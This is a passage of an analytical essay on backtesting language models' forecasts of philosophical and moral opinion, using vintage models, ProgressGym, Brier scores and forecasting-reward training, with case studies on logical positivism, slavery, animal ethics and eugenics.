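| Of authors who take a side in 1961–65, what share will accept that a statement is meaningless if it is not true by definition and no observation could bear on it? | Square the gap between the forecast and the actual share | Stance labels for authors in the journals |
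| Of authors who take a side in 1961–65, what share will accept that mathematics is true by definition? | Square the gap between the forecast and the actual share | Stance labels for authors in the journals |
| Will most people who defended the criterion in print by 1935, and who write about meaning in 1956–65, still defend some version of it? | Yes if more than half do; drop the question if there are fewer than five such people | Each person's last publication on the subject before 1966 |
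| Will "verify" and related words appear in a larger share of articles in 1961–65 than in 1931–35? | Compare the two shares | Word counts for the journals |
| Will a larger share of articles defend claims about a reality beyond all possible observation in 1961–65 than in 1931–35? | Compare the two shares | A random sample of articles, labelled with the dates hidden |
| Will the first multi-volume encyclopedia of philosophy to appear in English after 1960 describe the movement as over? | Yes if its main entry does; no if it doesn't, or if no such encyclopedia appears by 1970 | The entry itself |

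The question about early defenders is meant to distinguish philosophers changing their minds from turnover through retirement and hiring. Its answer depends heavily on what counts as "some version". Hempel eventually allowed only degrees of significance, Feigl decided in 1955 that the criterion gave only necessary conditions, and Carnap was still proposing a full criterion in 1956.

The question about "verify" measures how much attention philosophers paid to an idea, not whether they agreed with it. It uses word counts instead of Weatherson's topics because his program formed those topics from articles published up to 2013, so they partly reflect later philosophy.

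The encyclopedia question is the most affected by hindsight of the six, because anyone writing it today can look up Passmore's verdict. The developer could reduce the problem by asking the same question about every movement that philosophers were discussing in 1935.

### What counts as decline

A developer who still wants one overall question about positivism has to decide what would count as its decline. It could mean that philosophers gave up the slogan that the meaning of a statement is the method of its verification. It could also mean that they gave up the principle that some test of observability separates sense from nonsense, or the method of doing philosophy with formal logic and in close contact with science. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 in each case:

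| What declined | State of opinion in 1935 | Outcome by 1965 | Brier score for a forecast of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slogan | Well known, but Carnap and others had already dropped the strict version | 1 | 0.09 |
| The principle | Still under active development | Probably 1 | 0.09 |
| The method | Attracting followers | 0 | 0.49 |

A good score for predicting the slogan's decline would be the least informative, because a model might earn it without seeing anything that the positivists had missed. Verhaegh's *Logical Positivism* shows that by 1934 American philosophers generally identified the movement with a simple doctrine about verification in first-person experience. The positivists had encouraged this. Blumberg and Feigl's article, for example, doesn't mention Otto Neurath, whose view was much less rigid. A model trained mainly on English text might predict the failure of this simple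 doctrine without knowing that Carnap no longer held it.

The verdict on the verification principle depends on which version the developer asks about. Uebel, in *Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents*, divides the Vienna Circle's versions into two main types and asks which objections defeat each. Hempel said in 1991 that it was simply wrong to call the Circle's ideas outdated, because the fundamental objections did not affect Neurath's more pragmatic approach. But most philosophers in 1965 didn't make these distinctions, so a label based on their opinions would probably still be 1.

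The method did well. Richardson (2023), in *Logical Empiricism as Scientific Philosophy*, argues that the movement was committed to making philosophy scientific more deeply than to empiricism or logical analysis. On that view, much of it survived. Carnap helped make it normal for philosophers to treat probabilities as degrees of belief, and he strongly influenced the current interest in "conceptual engineering" (improving concepts instead of just analysing them). Nearly all American philosophers of science can trace their teachers back to Hans Reichenbach, who led the movement's Berlin branch. But with so broad a definition, almost any later philosophy could count as a success for positivism. It would be best to fix the definitions in advance and report all three scores.

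### Trends that stalled, reversed or came back

If every question in the backtest is about a theory that fell, a model can score well by always predicting that the theory will fall. The developer also needs to include theories with other histories, some of which are hard to label.

British idealism, the view that reality is ultimately mental or spiritual, dominated British philosophy around 1900. *A big-data contribution to the history of philosophy* (2020), a blog post on Weatherson's data, notes that it declined steeply in the journals after 1925. A model with a 1935 cutoff could predict the rest of the decline by extending the trend, so a 1900 cutoff would make a harder test. Behaviourism, which holds that psychology should study behaviour instead of inner experience, was gaining ground in America in 1935 but began to lose it in the late 1950s, so extending the trend would have failed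 there.

Ordinary language philosophers tried to solve or dissolve philosophical problems by examining how people normally use words. The movement barely existed in 1935, so a backtest on it needs a later cutoff, such as 1955. *A quantitative history of ordinary language philosophy* (Porter and Hansen, 2023) confirms the usual story that the movement rose in the 1940s and declined rapidly after the late 1960s, but also finds a "new wave" in the early 21st century. A developer would therefore record a decline if they scored the forecast as of 1990, but might not if they scored it as of 2015.

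Automatic labels would have been badly wrong here. Weatherson's program produced a topic he called ordinary language, which peaked in 1884, according to *2.24 Ordinary Language*, about sixty years before the movement began. The topic was based on plain words such as "really" and "surely". Porter and Hansen checked its 30 most-cited articles and counted only six as ordinary language philosophy.

Metaphysics is the most obvious revival to include, since the positivists wanted to abolish it. Weatherson reports in *A History of Philosophy Journals, Volume 1* that realism went from a fringe view to the mainstream one in metaphysics. However, Carnap used "metaphysics" for claims to knowledge deeper than science, and most later metaphysicians made no such claim. A question about whether metaphysics will recover must therefore be worded as carefully as one about whether positivism will decline. Virtue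 ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, is also a good case because it had few defenders in the English-language journals of 1935 but was one of the leading ethical theories in the 2020 survey.

But a developer who adds revivals by hand is still choosing cases by their outcomes. A model trained on ten declines and ten revivals would learn that half of all unpopular theories come back, which is surely far too many. The main score should still come from claims sampled from the journals of the cutoff year, with the famous cases as a separate check on whether the model can predict a reversal at all.

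### How many questions are enough

Suppose the developer compares two models on 40 questions, and the better one has a Brier score that is lower by 0.05 on average. The difference varies from question to question, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move the average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent questions:

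0.15/√40 ≈ 0.024, and 0.05/0.024 ≈ 2.1

A gap of 2.1 standard errors is fairly good evidence. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, less than 4% of the time. But that figure assumes the 40 questions are independent, which is unlikely because several are about the same shift.

| Independent shifts behind the questions | Standard error | Gap of 0.05, in standard errors |
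|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.024 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.047 | about 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

With ten independent shifts, equally good models would show a gap this large about 30% of the time. An average correlation of only 0.08 between the questions is enough to reduce 40 of them to the equivalent of ten, by the formula used earlier for philosophers with shared training.

The six questions about positivism may provide little more evidence than one independent question. For a gap of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, the developer would need about 36 independent shifts. These would have to come from many areas of philosophy and probably from several cutoff dates, which would require training several vintage models.

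### Rerunning the history

Positivism declined only once, so even a perfect forecast can't show whether the decline depended on accident. Perhaps the verification criterion would have lasted longer if Schlick had lived and the Circle had stayed in Vienna. Evans suggests using vintage models to explore counterfactual histories in which people combine ideas earlier than they did. A developer could use the same approach to explore a history without a particular event or argument.

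To save money, the developer could train one model on text up to 1935, then continue training several copies of it on different versions of the text from 1936 to 1950. Evans proposes this kind of forking as a cheaper way to make models with different cutoffs. One copy would get the real text, another the same text without Berlin's and Church's counterexamples, and a third altered news and letters in which the Circle never had to leave Vienna. Each would then forecast opinion in 1965. If the copy with the real text forecast an 80% chance that the criterion would lose support, the copy without the counterexamples 50%, and the copy without the exile 78%, the model's forecast would depend much more on the arguments than on the exile.

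Altering the text cleanly would be difficult. Other authors repeated the counterexamples, so the developer would have to find every discussion of them. A modern model would probably have to write the false news, and its training data includes what really happened. The results would also show only what the copies predict, which is a reason to trust them no more than the model's record on real history justifies.

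A more ambitious version would have groups of copies of the model write philosophy and reply to each other from 1935 onwards, with small random differences between runs. If the criterion lost support in 90 runs out of 100, its decline probably didn't depend on who died or emigrated. But all the copies would have learned to reason from the same text, so the runs might agree because of a shared mistake.

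## Backtesting on moral views of slavery and animals

In 1750 slavery was legal in almost every European colony in the Americas, and today hardly anyone defends it. Few opinions about meaning or knowledge have changed that completely. Moral opinions also leave a record outside philosophy, in laws, petitions and, more recently, surveys, which makes them attractive for backtests. But a test made up of changes we approve of, such as abolition, may measure how closely a model's answers match our moral views instead of how well it forecasts.

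### Nine centuries of values in ProgressGym

The most developed attempt to backtest moral forecasts is *ProgressGym*, which uses 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022, nearly all of it in English. *ProgressGym* divides the text by century, from the 13th to the 21st, and fine-tunes two sizes of Llama 3, a modern language model, on each century's text. The resulting 18 models, two per century, stand in for the people of their time.

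The developers measure a model's values by asking it 5,104 questions and converting the answers into a profile of 19 numbers. One question is about a student who has missed an assignment and could tell the professor about a family tragedy. Ten of the numbers describe which moral rules the model keeps in a dilemma, five describe how much weight it gives to concerns such as fairness and loyalty, and four describe its worldview. The developers compare two profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 when their numbers are in the same proportions.

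In each task, an AI moves through the centuries in order. It questions each century's model, and an algorithm trains the AI on the answers.

- In Follow, the AI should match the values of the century it has reached. The highest possible score is 8.
- In Predict, it should match the values of later centuries, and closeness to the latest ones counts most. The highest score is 45.
- In Coevolve, the AI's answers also change the values of the simulated people. The highest score is again 45.

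The simplest method is to train the AI on each century's answers as they arrive. This is close to a persistence forecast, since the AI always has the values of the present. The alternative is to extend the trend in the answers and train the AI on the answers it predicts.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, recorded as −1 and +1, and the answers for three successive centuries are −1, −1 and +1. A straight line through the last two points gives +3 for the next century and +5 for the one after. A curve through all three gives +5 and then +11, because the changes grow from 0 to 2, 4 and 6. (*ProgressGym* is inconsistent about which of these methods "second-order" extrapolation refers to.) The developers treat the size of the number as the strength of the preference and put that many copies of the answer in the training data, up to five. Two centuries ahead, both methods therefore turn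 a single recent switch into the strongest preference allowed. They would do the same for +1, −1 and +1, which looks more like noise than a trend.

The developers tried these methods with two training algorithms. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then rewards the AI for answers that this model rates highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the AI on the preferences without the separate model. The AI could either build on its training from the previous century or start afresh each time. These are the scores on Predict:

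| Method | RLHF, building on earlier training | RLHF, starting afresh | DPO, building on earlier training | DPO, starting afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 23.3 | 16.8 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 18.1 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 29.8 |

With RLHF, the best score for extrapolation was 29.5, compared with 23.3 for following. But training sometimes damaged the AI so badly that it could no longer answer questions, and it then scored zero for that round. *ProgressGym* suggests that second-order extrapolation did well because it was more stable. With DPO, which gave much steadier scores, following did best. The results, which *ProgressGym* describes as exploratory, are therefore little evidence that extending moral trends works better than assuming no change.

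The models also had a lot of information from after their supposed dates. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before it was fine-tuned, and the developers used another modern model to clean the old documents and translate them into modern English. They probably had too little old text to train from scratch. Their 60,221 early English books contain about 7 billion characters, or probably less than 2 billion tokens, while TypewriterLM's developers had 54 billion tokens and still got a weak model. There are also only nine time steps, and the experiments used only the smaller models. The developers of the historical models acknowledge that these can reflect historical values only to a limited extent.

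Even a perfect score would not show that an AI could have foreseen abolition, because the profile covers general priorities rather than opinions on particular practices. *ProgressGym* also concedes that extending existing trends can't easily predict new moral concepts, which may be a major cause of moral change.

Follow-up work has mostly addressed other questions. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examines how feedback between people and AI could make a false belief permanent, which is closer to Coevolve than to Predict. In 2026, Yakura and colleagues asked people to predict whether talkie, the model with a 1930 cutoff, would judge each of 12 situations good, bad or neither, and scored the predictions against talkie's answers. The scores can measure how well people understand talkie, but not whether people in 1930 would have agreed with it, because no survey from the time exists. A version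 of Predict that uses only models trained on old text does not seem to exist yet.

### What a forecaster could have known about slavery in 1750

Someone who extended the trends of 1750 would have predicted more slavery. The Atlantic slave trade was growing, and Georgia, the one British colony in America that had banned slavery, was about to allow it. But the main arguments against slavery were already in print. Defenders had inherited three justifications from Roman law, and Montesquieu answered each of them in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748):

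- The first was that a captor who may kill a prisoner of war may enslave him instead. Montesquieu replied that killing in war is lawful only when it is necessary, and a captor who has kept the prisoner alive obviously didn't need to kill him.
- The second was that people may sell themselves. Montesquieu replied that a sale requires a price, but everything a slave owns belongs to the master, so the seller receives nothing.
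- The third was that the children of slaves are slaves by birth. Montesquieu replied that people who can't sell themselves certainly can't sell a child who has not been born.

A model that could assess arguments might have noticed how weak the defences of slavery were. It would also have found opponents such as the Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, who protested against slavery in 1688. Philadelphia's Quakers later agreed, in 1758, to exclude from their business meetings members who bought or sold slaves. But the model would have found almost nothing by enslaved people, so a forecast of expert opinion in 1750 would have left out most of the people who knew slavery best. Ottobah Cugoano and Olaudah Equiano, who had both been enslaved, did not publish their attacks on slavery in London until the late 1780s.

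Adam Smith opposed slavery, but according to student notes published as *Lectures on Jurisprudence*, he said in the early 1760s that people's love of domination would probably make it perpetual. A reward for forecasting future consensus would have penalized him for that wrong forecast despite his moral insight. The usual worry about such a target is the reverse, that a model could forecast well without any moral insight.

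Arguments seem to explain the direction of philosophical opinion better than they explain when governments acted. William Paley condemned the slave trade in his 1785 textbook of moral philosophy, which Cambridge students read for decades, but Britain didn't ban the trade until 1807 or pass a law to end slavery in most of its colonies until 1833. Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that many people in Britain disliked slavery long before anyone organised against it. On his account, the American Revolution gave them a reason to act by making Britons anxious about their empire's moral standing.

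Revolts also contributed a lot to abolition. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose up in 1791, and France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794. Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, and France abolished it again in 1848. A forecast that French law would ban colonial slavery would therefore have been judged correct in 1795 but wrong in 1805. In Jamaica, a large revolt that began at the end of 1831 helped persuade the British Parliament that slavery could not last.

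Religion is harder to assess as a cause. Quakers and evangelical Christians led the British campaign, but slaveholders quoted the Bible too, so a forecaster would have needed to know which reading of it would prevail. Historians disagree about the role of economics. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery as its Caribbean colonies lost their economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave system was still growing and valuable when Britain banned the trade. If Drescher is right, economic data from the time would have misled a forecaster.

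A developer should therefore ask separate questions about philosophers' opinions and about the law. A model that predicts the opinions but not the laws may be good at judging arguments but bad at judging politics, and a single question about "the end of slavery" would not distinguish these two abilities.

### Animals as a live forecast

No current model can be tested fairly on forecasting moral views of slavery, because its training data includes the outcome. The treatment of animals is a better test, since philosophers are still divided on it and there is no outcome to look up.

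Jeremy Bentham set out the central argument in a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), where he wrote that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. He hoped that they might one day have rights. Yet in the same footnote he defended eating them, arguing that they don't anticipate their deaths and that we can kill them less painfully than nature would. A developer who labelled Bentham simply as "for animals" would misrepresent his view on eating meat.

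Peter Singer took the argument further in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He argued that if equal suffering matters equally, then species is no better a reason to discount a being's pain than race is. Since modern farms cause enormous suffering to produce food that most people could replace, he concluded that most people should stop buying it. Some critics reply that full moral status depends on the ability to reason or to make agreements. Singer answers that babies can't do these things either, and we don't think their pain matters less.

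In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 48.0% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward omnivorism, 26.5% toward vegetarianism and 18.4% toward veganism. In the same survey, 88.6% thought that cats are conscious and 65.3% thought that fish are, so many philosophers who accept eating meat must think that at least some animals are conscious. The disagreement over eating meat is therefore probably not mainly about whether animals feel anything. A model would have to forecast how much weight philosophers will give to animal suffering, as well as what scientists will discover about it.

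A developer could ask even the newest models now to predict what share of philosophers will accept omnivorism in the next survey. The persistence forecast is 48.0%, adjusted for any change in who answers. There is no trend to extend, because the surveys first included this question in 2020. But the developer would have to wait for the result, and a single result would be weak evidence of which model is better.

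It would be risky to predict that concern for animals will simply grow, because American opinion since 2001 has shifted on medical testing but hardly changed on fur. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who find medical testing on animals morally acceptable has fallen from almost two-thirds in 2001 to a little less than half. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* (2026) reports record-low acceptance of medical testing, but 57% still accepted buying clothes made of fur.

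Language models' direct moral judgments are not a substitute for forecasts. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) found that models were good at recognising statements that discriminate against animals but usually didn't call them wrong. Three versions of Claude Sonnet called them wrong only 19% to 30% of the time. Overall, the models tested judged statements about rabbits wrong 69% of the time, but statements about sheep only 27% of the time. This gap seems to reflect present-day custom more than a view about which animals can suffer.

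### Forecasting from the kinds of arguments people use

The best evidence that anyone can forecast moral change from arguments comes from research on the general public. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, tested what they call moral argument theory. It works roughly as follows:

1. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty matter to nearly everyone. Arguments about authority, loyalty and purity matter mainly to conservatives.
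2. People on both sides of an issue largely agree about which kinds of argument support which position.
3. Liberals therefore tend to move toward the position with more support from harm, fairness and liberty.
4. As that position becomes more common, conservatives hear more arguments for it, and they gradually move toward it too.

To measure a position's "argument advantage", the researchers gave people a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". People ticked the ones that could justify the position and, separately, the ones that could justify its opposite. If 50% ticked an argument for the position and 20% ticked it for the opposite, that argument scored 0.3. The argument advantage is the average score of the arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

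The forecast works with log odds, the logarithm of the share who hold an opinion divided by the share who don't. This stops a forecast from going below 0% or above 100%. Using trends up to 2018, the researchers estimated that

log odds later = log odds now + 0.24 × argument advantage × years

For example, an opinion with 50% support and an advantage of 0.2 should gain 0.48 in ten years, which would take its support to about 62%.

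The researchers first tested the method on past results of the General Social Survey, the American survey that Ghenis also used. They then published forecasts for 102 opinions before the next results came out, and 60 of those opinions were in the new survey. The table shows the average squared error, in percentage points squared:

| Forecast | 2010 to 2018 (63 opinions) | To 2021 (60 opinions) | To 2021, without 14 opinions |
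|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 44.9 | 32.7 | 21.3 |
| Past trend continues | 27.8 | 29.7 | 18.3 |
| Argument advantage | 19.9 | 29.7 | 15.7 |

The method's skill against the no-change forecast was 0.56 in the backtest but only 0.09 in the real forecast. It got the direction of change right for 68% of opinions in 2021, compared with 60% for projecting past trends. Part of the drop in skill was expected, since the real forecast covered about three years instead of eight. The pandemic also moved the survey online, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The 14 opinions in the last column were on subjects such as police violence and free speech for people who advocate a military takeover. The researchers thought that the protests over George Floyd's murder and the attack on the Capitol had changed these opinions suddenly. This explanation is plausible, but they chose which opinions to remove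 after seeing the results.

The backtest may also have had some temporal leakage. It used opinion data only up to 2010, but people rated the arguments years later, after living through much of the change. Someone who has watched gay marriage become popular may find it easier to think of fairness arguments for it. The effect may not be large, because supporters and opponents of a position gave very similar ratings. The 2021 result is still the more trustworthy of the two.

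Later tests by overlapping groups of researchers found the same general pattern. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* reports a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and opinion trends for 35 policies. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) compared argument advantage with changes on 33 issues in 94 societies and found a correlation of 0.63. They again measured the arguments after the changes, so the result supports the theory but isn't a forecast. The clearest exception was equal rights for legal immigrants, which lost support despite having one of the largest argument advantages. The researchers suggest that increased migration raised practical concerns that their measure of moral arguments doesn't include.

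It is less certain that the arguments cause the change. Strimling and colleagues report that earlier persuasion experiments had mixed results, but they cite a newer study in support of a causal effect. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) gave 375 people arguments on nine issues.

The theory's best-known success is the rise in support for gay rights, but that trend has recently reversed. The share of Americans who find gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 62% in 2026 (Gallup, *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak*, 2026). Most of the fall was among Republicans, who the theory predicts will follow everyone else. A defender could say that a political campaign has temporarily interrupted a long trend. The 2022 study includes forecasts up to 2030, which will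 make this claim testable.

For a developer interested in philosophy, the bigger limitation is that argument advantage does not measure the quality of arguments. Participants only say what kinds of argument people could use, so a bad argument about fairness counts as much as a decisive one. The research suggests that forecasters can predict moral change from the kinds of reasons people find acceptable. Such predictions draw on more than fashion, but they don't require philosophical insight. The method could still provide a useful baseline for the question about eating animals, since it needs no earlier trend. If a model can't beat that baseline, there is little reason to think its forecast depends on judging the arguments themselves.

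### Eugenics and the direction of progress

*ProgressGym* describes its approach as strictly value-neutral, with no assumption about the direction of moral progress. But its Predict score, which it calls a "measure of progress", rewards closeness to the values of later centuries. An AI that started with exactly the 21st-century profile would get the full score of 45, whatever that profile was. The score would therefore have counted a move toward slavery as progress if the 21st century had brought slavery back.

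The same circularity can affect the choice of questions. People who want examples of moral progress usually pick the abolition of slavery, votes for women and kinder treatment of animals. We call these progress because we judge them by today's morality, and in all of them people extended moral concern to a group they had neglected. A model can learn that pattern without understanding any of the arguments. If it always gives a probability of 0.9 that concern will widen, and concern did widen in every case, it gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If concern widened in only 60% of cases, the score is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5. The cases are also not independent. William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary campaign against the slave trade, also helped found Britain's first animal protection society, so several correct forecasts may reflect a single broad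 shift.

Eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children, is a useful counterexample. Francis Galton coined the word in 1883, and Indiana passed the first American compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. The US Supreme Court upheld a similar law in 1927, and about thirty states eventually had one. Many supporters were reformers who saw eugenics as scientific progress. Bertrand Russell defended sterilising people with severe mental disabilities in *Marriage and Morals* (1929). A committee of educated people asked in 1925 to list recent moral advances might well have included eugenics. Support collapsed after the Second World War, partly because of what Nazi Germany had done in its name, although some countries continued compulsory sterilisation into the 1970s.

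Developers could test two existing vintage models on this case. TypewriterLM's text ends in 1913, when support for eugenics was rising, and talkie's ends in 1930, shortly before the worst abuses. Talkie's corpus could include critics such as G. K. Chesterton, whose *Eugenics and Other Evils* (1922) warned about giving officials the power to decide who was unfit. If a model predicted the decline of eugenics because of this danger, that would be evidence of some insight. But it could make the same prediction by assuming that people always come to reject cruelty, so a developer would need to read its reasoning to tell the difference.

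As with positivism, a developer can reduce the bias by sampling claims from books of the time. A moral philosophy textbook from 1750 might discuss duelling, suicide, lending at interest and duties to God as well as slavery. Opinion on these topics moved in several directions, and some of the changes are hard to call progress or decline. Sampling this way makes the test a fairer measure of forecasting, but the test still can't show that the later opinions were better.

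A backtest might be able to identify moral improvements without relying on today's verdict. If people drop a view because its defence contradicts itself or depends on a factual error, we have a reason to call the change an improvement that someone at the time could have accepted. For example, Montesquieu's readers in 1750 could check whether the Roman justifications for slavery were consistent. This test won't settle disputes in which both sides are consistent and well informed, such as how much animal suffering matters compared with human pleasure.

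Whether eugenics stayed in decline also depends on how the question is worded. In the 2020 survey, 64.2% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that human genetic engineering is permissible, and 19.5% accepted or leaned toward the opposite view. Some critics would call this a revival of eugenics, while many defenders would say a parent's choice is completely different from compulsory sterilisation. A question about whether philosophers will accept "eugenics" would leave the grader to settle that dispute. A better question is whether philosophers will think a government may sterilise people without their consent.

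## Turning opinion forecasts into a reward, and what the model then learns

Nobody seems to have trained a model to forecast philosophical opinion, but several groups have trained models to forecast news events and the reception of academic papers.

### One round of training

In the 1935 example, the model writes an argument and a probability for each historical question, and gets a reward based on the probability's Brier score. In practice, the model writes several answers to each question. The training algorithm then makes answers that beat the group's average reward more likely, and the others less likely.

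A common algorithm for this, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), normally divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. This is a mistake in forecasting. Suppose the true chance is 0.7 and the model writes two answers, 0.6 and 0.8. The answer of 0.8 earns 0.06 more than the average if the event happens and 0.14 less if it doesn't. The average push towards 0.8 is 0.7 × 0.06 − 0.3 × 0.14 = 0, which is correct because both answers are equally far from 0.7. After the division, the two amounts become +1 and −1, so the average push towards 0.8 is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the model learns to overclaim.

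*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the division can also distort forecasts on questions with more than two possible answers. The division had a large effect in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), where a model put 39.3% of its forecasts within 10 percentage points of 0% or 100% when trained with it, and 7.9% when trained without it.

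Nothing in this process checks the argument, so if a bad argument happens to precede a good probability, the algorithm reinforces both. Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewarding a model for a single outcome can produce reasoning that merely rationalises that outcome.

### Training on news events

Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and then added 100,000 questions that a program had generated. They tested it on 1,265 later questions, counting any unreadable answer as a forecast of 50%:

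| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1, a leading model when it came out | 0.202 |
| The trained model (seven forecasts combined) | 0.190 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 |

The model saw each question only once, in order of date, because repeating questions led it to memorise outcomes. A developer working on philosophy would also need to train on one period and test on a later one. After a hundred rewards for forecasts about 1965, the 1935 model would have learned that positivism declined and metaphysics recovered, even if it had read nothing written after 1935, so other questions about the same years would no longer be a fair test.

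Philosophy also provides far fewer questions. Encouragingly, Ye and colleagues got good results from only 1,028 events by asking about each one on several dates. On a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, their model improved from 0.731 to 0.626, where giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771. But their events were much less closely related than the outcomes of philosophical debates, several of which may reflect a single shift in opinion.

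Developers can also ask open-ended questions, where the model isn't given a list of answers to choose from. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated 52,183 such questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model had to give a name and the probability that the name was right. A philosophical version might ask what the main objection to the positivists' criterion would be in 1965. A model can't answer that well just by predicting that the debate will remain unresolved.

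This format needs a different reward. Chandak and colleagues first tried a version of the Brier score that gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the probability the model states for its answer. If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right and the model states that probability, its expected reward is 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01, hardly more than the 0 it would get for stating a probability of zero. The model trained with this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding one point for every right answer raises the expected reward in this example to 0.11, and with that change "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. A developer training a model on philosophy would probably want the extra point, since new ideas are usually unlikely to be right.

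After this training, the model's confidence also matched its accuracy better on tests of factual knowledge and science that didn't involve predicting the future. Forecasting practice can therefore teach a general skill, but the skill that carried over was estimating how likely an answer is to be right, which is different from judging whether an argument is sound.

The exact scoring rule seems to matter less. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several on 965 questions, and every trained model had a lower Brier score than the original. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains a model on live questions as the answers come in, which removes most of the risk of leakage. It ran for eight consecutive days, but PhilPapers surveys would supply answers much less often, since the last two were eleven years apart.

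### Training on citations and journal rankings

The reception of academic work is closer to philosophical opinion than elections are. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to read the titles and abstracts of two papers and pick the one with more citations. They made 720,341 pairs, matched by field and date, and rewarded the models only for choosing correctly. In the tests, a model had to pick the right paper when shown the pair in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 82.7%, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4. On papers published after the training period, its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%.

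The evidence is mixed on whether the model learned to recognise good research or popular research. Its accuracy still improved by 8 to 12 points when both papers came from the same researcher or covered similar topics, so it wasn't just picking famous names and fashionable subjects. But it also got better at predicting which papers would attract more attention online. One example of its reasoning includes the papers' dates, the relevance of their topics and their "citation momentum", none of which bears on whether their claims are true.

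Tong and colleagues then used a small version of this judge to train another model to propose research ideas. A panel of language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the judge used in training was an ordinary model with no citation training, the figure was still 73.0%. The citation data therefore seem to account for only a modest part of the improvement, and nobody has tried out the ideas.

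Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* that citations depend on prestige and networks. They trained models to read a short description of a study's question and theory and predict which of four journal tiers had published it. In management research, their best model was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members, and an average of 31.1% for leading AI models.

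The model had practised on thousands of labelled examples from the same field, which makes this result less impressive. Gong and colleagues also accept that a journal's tier is only a proxy for quality. In philosophy, new editors may have changed what some journals published within a few years, so a model trained to predict tiers would partly learn the editors' preferences.

The models did better when they learned to output the tier directly than when reinforcement learning trained them to reason in writing first. This result is more troubling for a future-consensus target. If philosophy is similar, the most accurate forecaster may give no arguments, and a developer who wants them will have to accept worse forecasts.

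### The sociologist and the philosopher

A model could earn the reward by knowing what philosophers are likely to say or by recognizing which arguments are sound. In the 1935 example, either approach could lead to a forecast of a 70% chance that positivism would decline.

Their forecasts differ on the design argument, which infers a designer from the order in nature, much as we infer a watchmaker from a watch. David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) objected that the universe is not much like the things people make, and that its order wouldn't show that it had only one designer, or a good one. Suppose a developer asks two models with a 1779 cutoff whether most British philosophers will reject the design argument by 1809. The philosopher answers 0.7 because it judges Hume's objections to be strong. The sociologist answers 0.05 because Oxford and Cambridge give degrees only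 to members of the Church of England.

The sociologist was right. William Paley published a famous defence of the design argument in 1802, and the argument remained popular for decades. The sociologist's Brier score is 0.0025 and the philosopher's is 0.49. With a horizon of 150 years, the philosopher might have scored better, but partly because of Darwin's work.

A model with both skills would correctly rate Hume's objections as sound but still answer about 0.05, the same as a model that rated them as worthless. Their answers would differ only if someone asked whether the design argument is any good, and the reward never depends on the answer to that question.

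How much this matters depends on how often the two approaches conflict. Imagine 100 historical disputes. Each model answers 0.9 if its evidence points to a theory's decline and 0.1 if it doesn't. On 80 disputes they agree, and they are right 90% of the time. On the other 20 they disagree, and opinion follows the social evidence 60% of the time:

| Disputes | Sociologist's Brier score | Philosopher's Brier score |
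|---|---|---|
| 80 on which they agree | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 20 on which they disagree | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| All 100 | 0.138 | 0.170 |

Training on these disputes would favour the sociologist, entirely because of the 20 on which the two disagree. If opinion had followed the arguments in 60% of those 20, the scores would be reversed. What the model learns therefore depends on how often opinion in the historical record followed the arguments rather than non-evidential drivers. A developer could try to train mostly on disputes where opinion followed the sound arguments, but identifying them requires knowing which arguments were sound, and philosophy has no agreed list of right answers to check against.

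### Dai's objection

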